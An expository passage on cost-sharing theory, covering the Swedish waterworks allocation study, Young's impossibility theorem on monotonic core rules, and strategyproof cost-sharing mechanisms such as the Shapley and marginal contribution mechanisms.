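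Young then supposes that an overrun raises the total to 515 million, while the alternatives cost the same as before. Navigation would now add 128.7 million to a project for power alone but 147.6 million to one for power and flood control, so the costs are no longer submodular. The Shapley value charges navigation and power 380.1 million together, about 1.3 million more than a project for just those two would cost. The core isn't empty, so another exact division would have charged no group more than its own project would cost.

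### Seven rules for the Swedish waterworks

The Swedish study applies these rules to real costs. In 1970 the 18 municipalities drew most of their water from local wells and two lakes, Vombsjön and Ringsjön. Several of them had formed a company, Sydvatten, which was planning an 80-kilometer tunnel to a third lake outside the region. The tunnel's viability depended on how many other municipalities would join, which depended on what they would have to pay. Costs then rose sharply and demand grew more slowly than expected, which raised doubts about the company's population-based charges.

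Young and colleagues studied a smaller problem, the cost of meeting the 1980 demand that planners had forecast in 1970, before the tunnel could make any difference. The table names each of the six clusters after its main town. The first seven rows divide the joint cost of 83.82 million kronor by different rules, and the last two give costs for judging those divisions. All figures are in millions of kronor.

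| | Malmö | Helsingborg | Ängelholm | Lund | Trelleborg | Kävlinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 34.22 | 21.00 | 10.13 | 8.22 | 7.07 | 3.19 |
| Demand | 28.48 | 16.01 | 13.07 | 6.87 | 12.08 | 7.30 |
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | 16.66 | 13.28 | 19.54 | 10.90 | 17.82 | 5.62 |
| Shapley value | 16.94 | 10.71 | 20.01 | 10.37 | 19.18 | 6.61 |
| Nucleolus | 18.32 | 12.06 | 20.35 | 8.61 | 19.49 | 5.00 |
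| Per capita nucleolus | 18.54 | 12.52 | 20.03 | 9.07 | 19.71 | 3.94 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 18.82 | 12.46 | 20.36 | 8.67 | 19.99 | 3.52 |
| *Stand-alone cost* | 20.81 | 17.08 | 21.95 | 15.88 | 21.98 | 10.91 |
| *Marginal cost* | 12.89 | 9.85 | 17.36 | 6.40 | 14.06 | 0.82 |

The two proportional rules give very different results from the others. Dividing the cost in proportion to population charges Helsingborg and Malmö more than each would pay alone, and dividing it in proportion to demand does the same to Malmö. Both clusters own the pipelines from the lakes and can supply themselves cheaply, but neither rule accounts for this. Ängelholm and Trelleborg are far from the lakes and expensive to serve, and both rules charge them less than they add to the cost. Under the demand rule, Trelleborg would pay 12.08 million, although leaving it out would save 14.06 million.

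The charges under the separable costs-remaining benefits method are reasonable for each cluster but not for every group. Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund together pay 29.80 million, but these three neighbors could supply themselves for 27.26 million. This can happen because the method calculates marginal costs only for single clusters. Leaving out Malmö saves 12.89 million and leaving out Trelleborg saves 14.06 million, but leaving out both saves 34.87 million, since much of the expense remains as long as either needs water. The pair pays 34.48 million, slightly less than the cost it adds.

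The Shapley value does better but is also outside the core. It charges Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund 27.69 million, which is 0.43 million more than their stand-alone cost. The other three clusters therefore pay 0.43 million less than they add to the total cost, by the equivalence proved above. An overcharge of less than 2% might not make anyone leave, especially as the cost estimates were rough, but all three versions of the nucleolus avoid it.

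### What happened after a cost overrun

A planner usually has to choose a rule before the final cost is known, and by the time it is known, the users have given up their alternatives. Young and colleagues therefore ask how each rule would divide the cost if the joint project cost 4 million kronor more than planned and the cost of every smaller group stayed the same. This could happen if the overrun came from something only the full group would build, such as a long tunnel. The table shows the change in each cluster's charge, in millions of kronor.

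| | Malmö | Helsingborg | Ängelholm | Lund | Trelleborg | Kävlinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable costs-remaining benefits | +0.65 | +0.91 | +1.88 | +0.07 | +0.65 | −0.16 |
| Shapley value | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Nucleolus | +0.84 | +1.19 | +0.41 | +1.19 | +0.84 | −0.49 |
| Per capita nucleolus | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Proportional nucleolus | +0.32 | +0.74 | +0.25 | +1.17 | +0.32 | +1.20 |

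Under the nucleolus, Kävlinge would pay about half a million less because the project had become more expensive. The separable-costs method would also lower its charge, but by less. Young finds the same fault in that method with the Tennessee figures, where raising the total cost from 515 to 518 million dollars lowers the charge for power by 169,000 dollars.

The study's cost figures explain why the nucleolus reduces Kävlinge's charge even though the project's cost has risen. The overrun adds 4 million to every cluster's marginal cost. Helsingborg and Lund had each been paying only about 2.2 million more than theirs, so their old charges would no longer cover it. The nucleolus raises each of those charges by 1.19 million to limit the resulting subsidy. The increases bring the combined bill for Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund above the 27.26 million they would pay as a separate group, and the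 nucleolus reduces Kävlinge's charge to limit that overcharge.

The overrun is less than 5%, but it also empties the core, which previously contained many divisions. The five clusters other than Ängelholm could supply themselves for 66.46 million, the five other than Helsingborg for 73.97 million, the five other than Lund for 77.42 million, and Ängelholm, Helsingborg and Lund together for 43.22 million. Each of the six clusters belongs to exactly three of these four groups. If no group pays more than it would cost to supply itself, three times the total payment is therefore at most 261.07 million, and the total payment is at most 87.02 million. The project now costs 87.82 million, so any division that covers the cost makes at least one of these groups overpay. The project is still the cheapest plan, since the best alternative, with Malmö and Trelleborg on their own, would cost 88.36 million.

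Young and colleagues concluded that the separable-costs method may be one of the worst and that the proportional nucleolus deserved serious consideration. The proportional nucleolus divides an overrun in proportion to what each user saves by taking part, which they thought fairer than dividing it equally. Three years later, Young favored the ordinary nucleolus for one-time investments and public utility prices, where staying in the core matters most, but noted that the per capita nucleolus handles overruns better.

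### Young's impossibility theorem

A rule is monotonic in the total if nobody's charge falls when the total cost rises and the costs of smaller groups stay the same. The nucleolus fails this test, but other core rules pass it, including the per capita nucleolus, which always divides a change in the total equally. But when the core is empty, the per capita nucleolus can charge a user more than its stand-alone cost and can pay users who add nothing to the cost. *Aggregate monotonic stable single‐valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that, for any number of users, some rule picks a core allocation whenever one exists, is monotonic in the total, never charges a user more than its stand-alone cost, charges nothing to users who add no cost, and charges interchangeable users equally.

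A stronger condition, coalitional monotonicity, requires that if one group's saving rises and no other group's saving changes, no member of that group gets less. Young proved that with five or more users no core rule meets this condition. This matters inside a company, where the managers of several divisions may find a way to work together more cheaply. If the improvement lowers a manager's share of the savings, that manager has a reason not to make it.

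His example has five users and is easiest to follow in terms of savings. The table lists the groups that matter. Any other group saves as much as the listed group inside it with the largest savings, or nothing if it contains no listed group.

| Group | Saving before | Saving after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
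| All five | 11 | 12 |

Each user belongs to exactly three of the first five groups, so the amounts these groups receive add up to three times the total. Before the change, the total is 11 and the groups must receive at least 33 in all, so each group must receive exactly what it could save. Only one core allocation does this: 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1 for users 1 to 5. After the change, the total is 12 and the groups must receive at least 36, so the only core allocation is 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3.

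Users 2 and 4 belong to both of the groups whose savings rose, but user 2's share falls from 1 to 0 and user 4's from 7 to 6. If we raise the saving of all five users first and then that of the group of four, the core is nonempty at every stage. A coalitionally monotonic rule could not lower either user's share at either step, so no core rule can be coalitionally monotonic.

*Core and monotonic allocation methods* (Housman and Clark 1998) showed that the conflict arises with as few as four users, and that with three, infinitely many core rules avoid it. A four-user example in *Monotonic core solutions* (Arin 2010) also shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that users 1 and 2 each own a well, users 3 and 4 each own a pump, and a well and a pump together save 12. All four users save 24, and any three save only 12. In the core, both well owners get the same amount, w, and both pump owners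 get 12 − w. Otherwise, the well owner who gets less and the pump owner who gets less would together receive less than the 12 they could save as a pair.

Suppose that user 2 digs a second well, so that users 2, 3 and 4 can save 24 without user 1. User 1 is no longer needed and gets nothing. Either pump owner could then team up with user 1 and keep the entire 12 that the pair saves, so each pump owner must receive 12, which leaves nothing for user 2. Under a monotonic rule, user 2 can't lose when its own group can save more, so it must have started with nothing, and w is 0. Suppose instead that user 4 buys a second pump. By the same reasoning, user 4 must have started with nothing, so w is 12. Since w can't be both 0 and 12, no monotonic rule can always give every group at least what it could save on its own.

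The cause is competition, because a well is worth little in a bargain when wells become plentiful, even to the person who dug the new one. The core reflects this by giving every group what it could obtain elsewhere. The loss therefore doesn't come from a badly designed formula, and monotonicity may not always be the right requirement. *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions* (Tauman and Zapechelnyuk, 2010) uses a four-player example to argue that even monotonicity in the total is unappealing in some economic settings.

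Weakening the monotonicity requirement doesn't help much. Arin required monotonicity only where the two cores contain allocations that permit it, and proved that even this is impossible. Arin left open whether a still weaker version is achievable. Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, allow a rule to propose a set of core allocations instead of a single one, and find that the impossibility holds for four or more users. It also holds for selections from the bargaining set, a larger collection of divisions in which every objection by one user against another has a valid counterobjection.

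The game theorist Michael Maschler concluded that anyone who considers monotonicity essential, for instance because it provides incentives, should sometimes give up the core. The Shapley value is then the natural choice, because it is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies Young's strong monotonicity. In *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation*, Csóka and Pintér (2015) show that the same conflict arises in finance. If a bank or insurer uses a coherent measure of risk, a standard type under which pooling never increases risk, it can't divide its total risk among its units by a rule that satisfies both strong monotonicity and the core conditions.

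With submodular costs the conflict disappears, because the Shapley value is both in the core and monotonic. Even then, the nucleolus and its per capita version can violate monotonicity. In a six-user example from Arin, the saving of the full group rises from 10 to 12 and that of the first five users from 4 to 8. The per capita nucleolus reduces the first user's share of the saving from 5 to about 4.1, although that user belongs to both groups.

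### Whether users would join one at a time

Submodular costs make the Shapley value stable once everybody has joined. Lim asks whether users would reach that point if they joined one at a time and each paid the cost they added. In this model, a user who hasn't joined is picked at random and can either join at once or let another outsider go first. Everybody has to join eventually, so users choose only when to join.

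With submodular costs, a user can lower its expected share by waiting to join. If chance picks town A first, A can join and pay 6.5 million dollars. If it waits and takes the next offer it gets, it is equally likely to join second or last. It would pay 6.1 or 6.5 million in second place, depending on whether B or C went first, and 5.3 million in last place. The average is 5.8 million, so A should wait. B and C have the same reason to wait. Lim proves that, with submodular costs, every user is willing to join immediately only if cooperation saves nothing.

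The remedy is to change the payments made as the group forms and keep the final shares. For every group that might form, the planner divides the group's saving among its members. Whenever a new member joins, each member receives the difference between its new share and its previous one. Suppose the planner uses Shapley shares. If the towns join in the order A, B, C, town A receives nothing at first, 0.2 million when B joins and 0.267 million when C joins. If A joins last, it receives 0.467 million at once. A's total is the same in every order, so it gains nothing by waiting.

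The payments at each step also add up to exactly the saving that step creates, so the planner never needs outside money. Lim proves that this method can produce any efficient division, as long as the planner may sometimes collect money from members as well as pay them.

Simpler payment rules can change the final shares. Lim also studies a rule under which the existing members split equally whatever part of a new saving doesn't go to the newcomer, with payments kept as close as possible to the original ones. In a game where users 1 and 2 create the whole saving and user 3 contributes nothing, this rule gives user 3 a positive share. Under these payments, everybody has a reason to join on time, but users 1 and 2 also have a reason to leave, because they receive less than they could obtain without user 3.

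## Exact cost recovery, truthful reports and serving the right users

Every rule so far divides a cost among a given set of users. A planner who must also decide whom to serve needs to know what the service is worth to each user, and often only the users know that.

Asking the towns what the water is worth to them gives them a reason to lie. Suppose it is worth 10 million dollars to A, 10 million to B and 0.9 million to C. Including C adds only 0.3 million to the cost, so economic efficiency requires serving all three towns. C's Shapley share is 1.033 million, which is more than the water is worth to it. To keep C in the project, the planner has to lower its bill to 0.9 million or less and charge A and B the difference. But C can lower its bill further by claiming that the water is worth only 0.4 million. The planner would still serve C, and could charge it no more than 0.4 million.

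A user's gain is the service's true value to it minus its payment if it gets the service, and zero if it stays out and pays nothing. A procedure is strategyproof if no user can increase this gain by misreporting its value, whatever the others report. *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) recounts that in the 1970s Green, Kohlberg and Laffont, and also Roberts, showed that no procedure can always be strategyproof, budget balanced and economically efficient.

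Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good*, give a short proof for two users and a service that costs the same whether one or both use it. If the cost is 12, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the service is worth 12 to user 1 and 0.1 to user 2. Adding user 2 costs nothing, so economic efficiency requires serving both. User 2 pays at most 0.1, since otherwise it would rather stay out.
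2. Now suppose the service is worth 12 to each of them. User 2 could claim that it is worth only 0.1, still get the service, and pay at most 0.1. Telling the truth has to be at least as good, so user 2 must pay at most 0.1 here too.
3. The same argument applies to user 1. Together they pay at most 0.2 toward a cost of 12.

The proof assumes voluntary participation, meaning that no truthful user ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. The general theorem doesn't need this assumption. Without it, the planner can avoid a deficit but will sometimes collect more than the total cost. The conflict disappears when cooperation saves nothing, because the planner can then offer each user the service at its stand-alone cost. Otherwise, good incentives conflict with an exact total, much as they did in Holmström's teams.

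*Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (Moulin and Shenker, 2001) compares strategyproof mechanisms that give up budget balance with ones that give up economic efficiency. It assumes that costs are submodular and never fall when a user joins.

### The marginal contribution mechanism

The procedure that keeps economic efficiency works in three steps:

1. Ask every user what the service is worth to it.
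2. Serve the group for which total reported value minus cost is greatest. Call this greatest surplus w(N).
3. For each user i in that group, find the greatest surplus possible without it, w(N without i), and charge

payment of i = uᵢ − [w(N) − w(N without i)]

where uᵢ is the value that i reported. Moulin and Shenker's 1996 working paper, *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, calls this the marginal contribution mechanism, because a user's net gain is the amount it adds to the surplus.

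Lying doesn't help a user because the report doesn't affect w(N without i), only which group gets the service. The user's gain is that group's surplus, counted at the user's true value, minus a fixed amount. The user therefore wants the planner to choose the group with the greatest true surplus, and the planner does so if the user tells the truth.

These are the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments in the Danish electricity study. Each user pays for the harm they cause to others, including whoever covers the cost. In a single-item auction, for example, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

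Suppose a service costs 12 however many people use it, and four users value it at 11.9, 5.9, 3.9 and 2.9. These values add up to 24.6, so serving all four produces a surplus of 12.6. Without user 1, the other three would still get the service at the same cost, because their values add up to 12.7, which is more than 12. User 1's presence therefore doesn't harm the others, so the mechanism charges user 1 nothing. The same is true for each of the other users. The mechanism serves the right users but collects no money, which leaves a deficit of 12.

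Users do pay when the service depends on them. If there were only users 1 and 2, neither user's value alone would cover the cost. Each would pay the amount by which the other's value falls short of the cost, so user 1 would pay 6.1 and user 2 would pay 0.1.

For any submodular costs, the largest possible deficit is the amount that marginal-cost charges leave unpaid when everybody gets the service. For the three towns, that is 2.4 million dollars. The deficit can't exceed the total cost if adding a user never lowers the cost. In the Danish study, adding a user could lower the cost, and the deficit was larger than the total cost.

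A cheaper project can increase the deficit. If the joint waterworks cost 10.4 million instead of 10.6 million, each town's marginal cost would fall by 0.2 million. Towns that valued the water highly would together pay 0.6 million less, so the deficit would rise from 2.4 to 2.8 million. Moulin and Shenker point out that an agency concerned only with the deficit may then have a reason to reject the cheaper technology.

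Groups can also exploit the mechanism easily. In one of Moulin and Shenker's examples, a service costs 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three, and the users value it at 4, 1.2 and 1.2. The best plan serves only user 1 and yields a surplus of 1. But if users 2 and 3 both claim a value of 4, the mechanism serves all three and charges them 1 each. Users 2 and 3 each gain 0.2 and user 1 gains 2, but the planner is left with a deficit of 3 and the true surplus falls to 0.4.

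That lie needs coordination, since user 2 would have to pay 1.8 if it lied alone. Other lies don't carry this risk. Suppose a service costs 6 for one user and 8 for two, and each of two users values it at 5. If both tell the truth, each pays 3. If user 1 claims a value of 7, it still pays 3, but user 2 pays only 2. User 1 loses nothing by lying, so user 2 could persuade it with a small favor.

A better payment formula can't fix these problems. Moulin and Shenker prove that, apart from how it breaks ties, this procedure is the only strategyproof and economically efficient one that respects voluntary participation and never pays users. A related procedure, the pivotal mechanism, never runs a deficit, but it can leave users worse off than if they had stayed out. For a more general class of decisions, *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget* (2024) addresses the possible need for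 outside money by studying which economically efficient mechanism requires the least.

### The Shapley mechanism

The other procedure always collects the exact cost. It works like an auction with rising prices:

1. Start with all the users.
2. Calculate each remaining user's Shapley share of the cost of serving the remaining group.
3. Remove every user whose reported value is below its share.
4. Repeat the calculation for those who are left, until everybody accepts. Serve them and charge them their shares.

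In the four-user example, the users who remain split the cost of 12 equally.

| Round | Users remaining | Share of each | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | User 4, who values the service at 2.9 |
| 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | User 3, at 3.9 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 6 | User 2, at 5.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | User 1, at 11.9 |

The mechanism serves nobody. The budget balances, since there is no cost and no revenue, but the users lose the whole surplus of 12.6. Each user refuses a price only 0.1 above what the service is worth to them, and each refusal raises the price for those who remain.

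The values in this example are about as unfavorable as they can be. Towns A, B and C value the water at 10, 10 and 0.9 million dollars. C refuses to pay 1.033 million, so A and B go ahead without C and pay 6.3 and 4.0 million. Including C would have cost 0.3 million, so the loss is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 million.

### Why shares must not rise as more users join

The Shapley mechanism is strategyproof only if no user's share rises when others join the group, a property called cross-monotonicity. The Shapley value has this property whenever costs are submodular, because a newcomer comes before user i in some joining orders and its presence never raises the cost that i adds. Town A's share falls from 6.5 million alone to 6.3 million with B and 6.033 million with both other towns.

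The taxi example shows what goes wrong without it. The Shapley share is 1/2 each when two passengers ride and 2/3 each when three do, so a third passenger raises the price for the other two. Suppose passengers 1, 2 and 3 value the ride at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. At a price of 2/3, passengers 1 and 3 refuse, and passenger 2 then refuses to pay the full fare of 1. But if passenger 1 claims a value of 0.7, only passenger 3 drops out in the first round. The price falls to 1/2, and passenger 1 gets a ride worth 0.6 for 0.5.

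With cross-monotonic shares, the price never falls as users drop out, so nobody regrets having refused. The same property also defeats lies by groups. Suppose some users lie together, and let S′ be the set of users served as a result. Could S′ include anyone whom the mechanism would have removed if everyone had told the truth?

When the first such user was removed in the truthful procedure, all of S′ was still present, so the share it refused was no higher than its share in S′. In S′ it therefore pays more than the service is worth to it. If it is one of the liars, the lie has hurt it. If it isn't, it reported its true value and would have refused that share, so it could not be in S′. A lie that hurts none of the liars therefore can't add anyone to the group. It can only shrink the group, which never lowers a share, so no liar gains.

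In the four-user example, user 4 could save the service by claiming a value of 3, but would then pay 3 for something worth 2.9. But the result doesn't cover bribes. User 1 would gain 8.9 if all four got the service, and could pay 0.2 to user 4 in return for the false claim.

Cross-monotonicity is a stronger requirement than stability. If the members of a group S pay no more when others join, then together they pay at most c(S), so the shares are in the core. The core is empty for three taxi passengers, so no exact division of their costs can be cross-monotonic. Shares can also be in the core without being cross-monotonic. The nucleolus is in the core whenever the core isn't empty, but Moulin and Shenker note that it isn't cross-monotonic.

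Moulin proved that every budget-balanced procedure that users can't manipulate by lying together works like this one, with some cross-monotonic rule in place of the Shapley value. He assumed that participation is voluntary, that users are never paid, and that anyone can get the service by reporting a high enough value. For example, a planner may rank the users by seniority and charge each one what it adds to the cost of serving those ranked below it. If costs are supermodular, meaning that a user adds more cost when joining a larger group, as on a congested network, such rankings are almost the only option, and the planner can't treat equal users equally.

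Moulin and Shenker preferred budget balance to economic efficiency because of this freedom to choose a rule and the resistance to joint lies. Their preference is easiest to accept when no outside money is available to cover a deficit. When it is available, a deficit does less harm than a lost surplus. A deficit of 12 moves money from taxpayers to users who get a service worth 24.6, while nobody receives the surplus of 12.6 that the Shapley mechanism loses.

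The marginal contribution mechanism can also be easier to compute than the Shapley mechanism. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker studied networks that send one transmission to many receivers along a branching tree. They proved that the marginal contribution mechanism needs only two messages per link, and gave evidence that the total number of messages the Shapley mechanism needs grows with the square of the network's size.

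### The smallest worst-case loss

Among all cross-monotonic rules that divide the cost exactly, the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case loss of surplus. Moulin and Shenker prove this using Hart and Mas-Colell's potential function P. Each user's marginal contribution to P is that user's Shapley value.

For any cross-monotonic rule, we can build a bad case like the one with four users. We put the users in some order and let each one value the service at slightly less than the share it would be charged if only it and the users after it remained. If all these shares are positive, the users refuse one after another until nobody is left. The lost surplus is almost the sum of these shares minus c(N). No other values can cause a larger loss, so the order with the largest sum gives the rule's worst case.

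The average of this sum over all orders is P(N) for every rule. When a group S of s users remains, each is equally likely to refuse next, so the share of the one who does averages c(S)/s, however the rule divides c(S). A rule can therefore lower the sum for one order only by raising it for another, and the largest sum is as small as possible when every order gives the same sum. Only the Shapley value achieves this. Its shares are marginal contributions to P, so they telescope to P(N) in every order.

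The worst loss under the Shapley mechanism is therefore P(N) − c(N). For the towns, P(N) is 11.533 million dollars, so the planner can lose at most 0.933 million. The loss comes close to this maximum if A values the water at just under 6.033 million, B at just under 4.0 million and C at just under 1.5 million.

Suppose the planner instead charged C its stand-alone cost, B what it adds to the cost of serving C, and A what it adds to the cost of serving both. If each town valued the water at just under its stand-alone cost, C would refuse to pay 1.5 million. B would then face its own stand-alone cost of 4.2 million and refuse, and A would refuse 6.5 million for the same reason. The towns would lose nearly the whole saving of 1.6 million.

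Moulin and Shenker never mention fairness in their argument, not even equal treatment of equal users. But they consider only the worst case, and a planner who has some idea of the users' values might prefer a rule that does better on average.

### How the loss grows with the number of users

Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that, for submodular costs, the surplus lost by the Shapley mechanism is at most

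(H_k − 1) × cost of the optimal outcome, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

and k is the number of users in the optimal outcome. With four users, H₄ is about 2.083. If the cost is 12, the loss is therefore at most 13, and the example came close to that with 12.6. The bound grows slowly, from 1.9 times the cost for ten users to 4.2 times for a hundred and 6.5 times for a thousand.

The general bound is tight for a service whose cost doesn't depend on the number of users, because each refusal shifts as much of the cost as possible onto the others. The loss is smaller when the cost rises with the number of users. If serving s users costs √s, the worst loss is about equal to the cost of serving the whole group, however large the group is. For the towns, the general bound allows a loss of 8.8 million dollars, more than nine times the true maximum.

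The loss of surplus is compared with the cost because comparing it with the available surplus would not distinguish good procedures from bad ones. Dobzinski and Ovadia explain that no strategyproof procedure that always covers the cost can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best surplus, however small, so all such procedures would score zero.

The comparison with cost is still informative about the surplus when the service is worth much more than it costs. With four users and a cost of 12, the Shapley mechanism loses at most 13 of surplus. If the best possible surplus is 26, the users get at least half of it, and if it is 130, they get at least 90%.

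Social cost is another measure that avoids the problem. It adds the cost of the service to the value lost by everyone left out. The Shapley mechanism's social cost is at most H_k times the lowest possible. In the four-user example it is 24.6 because the mechanism serves nobody, while serving all four would have a social cost of 12.

Moulin and Shenker compare the worst loss of surplus with the marginal contribution mechanism's worst deficit. The loss never exceeds the deficit with two or three users, but it can with more. For a service with a fixed cost, the loss first exceeds the deficit at four users, when the loss is 13 and the deficit is 12.

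### Recovering only part of the cost

If the planner has a little outside money, a discount may prevent some of these refusals. With 5% off every share, the four users would each pay 2.85, and all would accept. They would pay 11.4 in total, so a subsidy of 0.6 would preserve a surplus of 12.6.

A discount doesn't always remove the problem. If the users' values were just below the discounted shares, at about 11.4, 5.7, 3.8 and 2.85, they would again refuse one after another and lose almost 11.75. The discount also creates a new kind of loss. Four users who valued the service at 2.9 each would accept a price of 2.85, although the service costs 12 and is worth only 11.6 to them in total.

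Larger discounts reduce the first kind of loss and increase the second. Roughgarden and Sundararajan find that a good compromise is to divide every Shapley share by √H_n, where n is the number of users. The social cost is then at most 2√H_n − 1 times the lowest possible. With a thousand users, the planner recovers at least 37% of the cost, and the upper limit on the social cost falls from about 7.5 times the lowest possible to about 4.5 times. For submodular costs in general, no procedure based on cross-monotonic shares can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, even if it recovers very little of the cost.

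Planners may also have to relax budget balance because no exact division is cross-monotonic. For the taxi passengers, the alternative to recovering only 75% of the cost from a group of three is to charge a lone passenger 1 and each passenger in a group of two or three 2/3. This always covers the cost but collects a third more than the cost from a pair.

The same problem arises when users need the cheapest network that connects them to a supplier, because these costs aren't generally submodular. Jain and Vazirani designed cross-monotonic charges for such networks that cover the cost and collect at most twice that amount. Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that the resulting loss, relative to cost, grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the number of users. They also prove that this growth is unavoidable for any cross-monotonic charges that cover the cost and stay within a fixed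 multiple of it.

### Whether other procedures do better

These comparisons leave open whether a quite different procedure could lose less. Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2018) prove in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* that, for a service with a fixed cost, the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss among deterministic, strategyproof and budget-balanced procedures that treat equal reports equally. Unlike the earlier comparisons, this result does not require the procedures to resist joint lies. According to Roughgarden and Sundararajan, the same research also showed that the loss still grows logarithmically if the procedure may use chance and needs only to balance the budget approximately.

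Massó and colleagues allow procedures to collect more than the cost. With two users, the Shapley mechanism is still the best, and loses at most half the cost. With three or more, they construct procedures with a smaller worst-case loss. But these procedures sometimes serve one user instead of another who values the service more, and they can stop serving a user after everyone's value has risen. If either behaviour is forbidden, the Shapley mechanism is again the best.

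Some rules improve efficiency by giving up the requirement that groups can't gain by misreporting together. In *Strategy-proof cost sharing under increasing returns*, Hashimoto and Saitoh (2015) find that when average cost falls as output grows, some strategyproof rules have a smaller worst-case loss than charging everyone the average cost. Their working paper lists budget balance among the conditions these rules meet. Roughgarden, in *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, reports that requiring only strategyproofness can permit exponentially more efficient procedures for some costs that aren't submodular, such as those that arise when a planner must choose which facilities to open and each can serve a particular set of users.

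Dobzinski and Ovadia found a way to make Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments cover the cost. Their "potential mechanism" chooses the group and calculates payments as if serving S cost P(S) instead of c(S). Each user then pays at least its marginal contribution to P, which is its Shapley share, so the payments add up to at least c(S).

This works for any cost function, including the one for taxis. P is 1 for one passenger, 1.5 for two and about 2.17 for three. If the passengers value the ride at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.65, the mechanism serves the first two and charges them 0.65 and 0.8. The mechanism is strategyproof and in this case picks the best group, but it collects 1.45 for a taxi that costs 1.

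For a single service with submodular costs, the Shapley mechanism serves everyone the potential mechanism serves, because each of those users values the service at no less than their Shapley share. It can also serve users whom the potential mechanism leaves out. If three users each value a service at 5 and it costs 12, the Shapley mechanism serves them at 4 each. The potential mechanism serves nobody, because P is 22 and the users' total value is only 15.

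The mechanism is mainly useful for problems with several services, such as a pool and a gym, where users may value a combination at more or less than the sum of its parts. Dobzinski and Ovadia show that when costs are submodular, its social cost is at most H_n times the lowest possible. They left open how much it can overcharge when costs are only subadditive, and groups of users can still gain by misreporting together.

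### Users with more than one identity

All these procedures assume that the planner knows how many users there are, but online, one person can register under several names. Mazorra (2023), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, shows that neither the Shapley mechanism nor the marginal contribution mechanism is safe against this.

In the four-user example, suppose user 1 registers twice. The mechanism now counts five users and offers each a share of 2.4, which they all accept. User 1 pays 4.8 for its two identities and gains 7.1. The other three gain 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the double registration recovers the entire surplus of 12.6.

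False names do little harm here because a second identity helps its owner only if the lower price per share keeps in others who would have refused. If everybody would have accepted anyway, the owner just pays for two shares. Mazorra proves that, when costs are submodular and depend only on the number of users, the Shapley mechanism keeps its H_n guarantee on social cost even if users create false identities, as long as they avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

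Preventing false names altogether leads to a much higher worst-case social cost. For a service with a fixed cost, Mazorra considers deterministic, strategyproof procedures that ignore users' names, respect voluntary participation, never run a deficit and give nobody a reason to use a false identity. Under a technical continuity condition, any such procedure for n users has a worst-case social cost more than (n + 1)/2 times the lowest possible. For a hundred users, this ratio is over 50, compared with about 5.2 for the Shapley mechanism.
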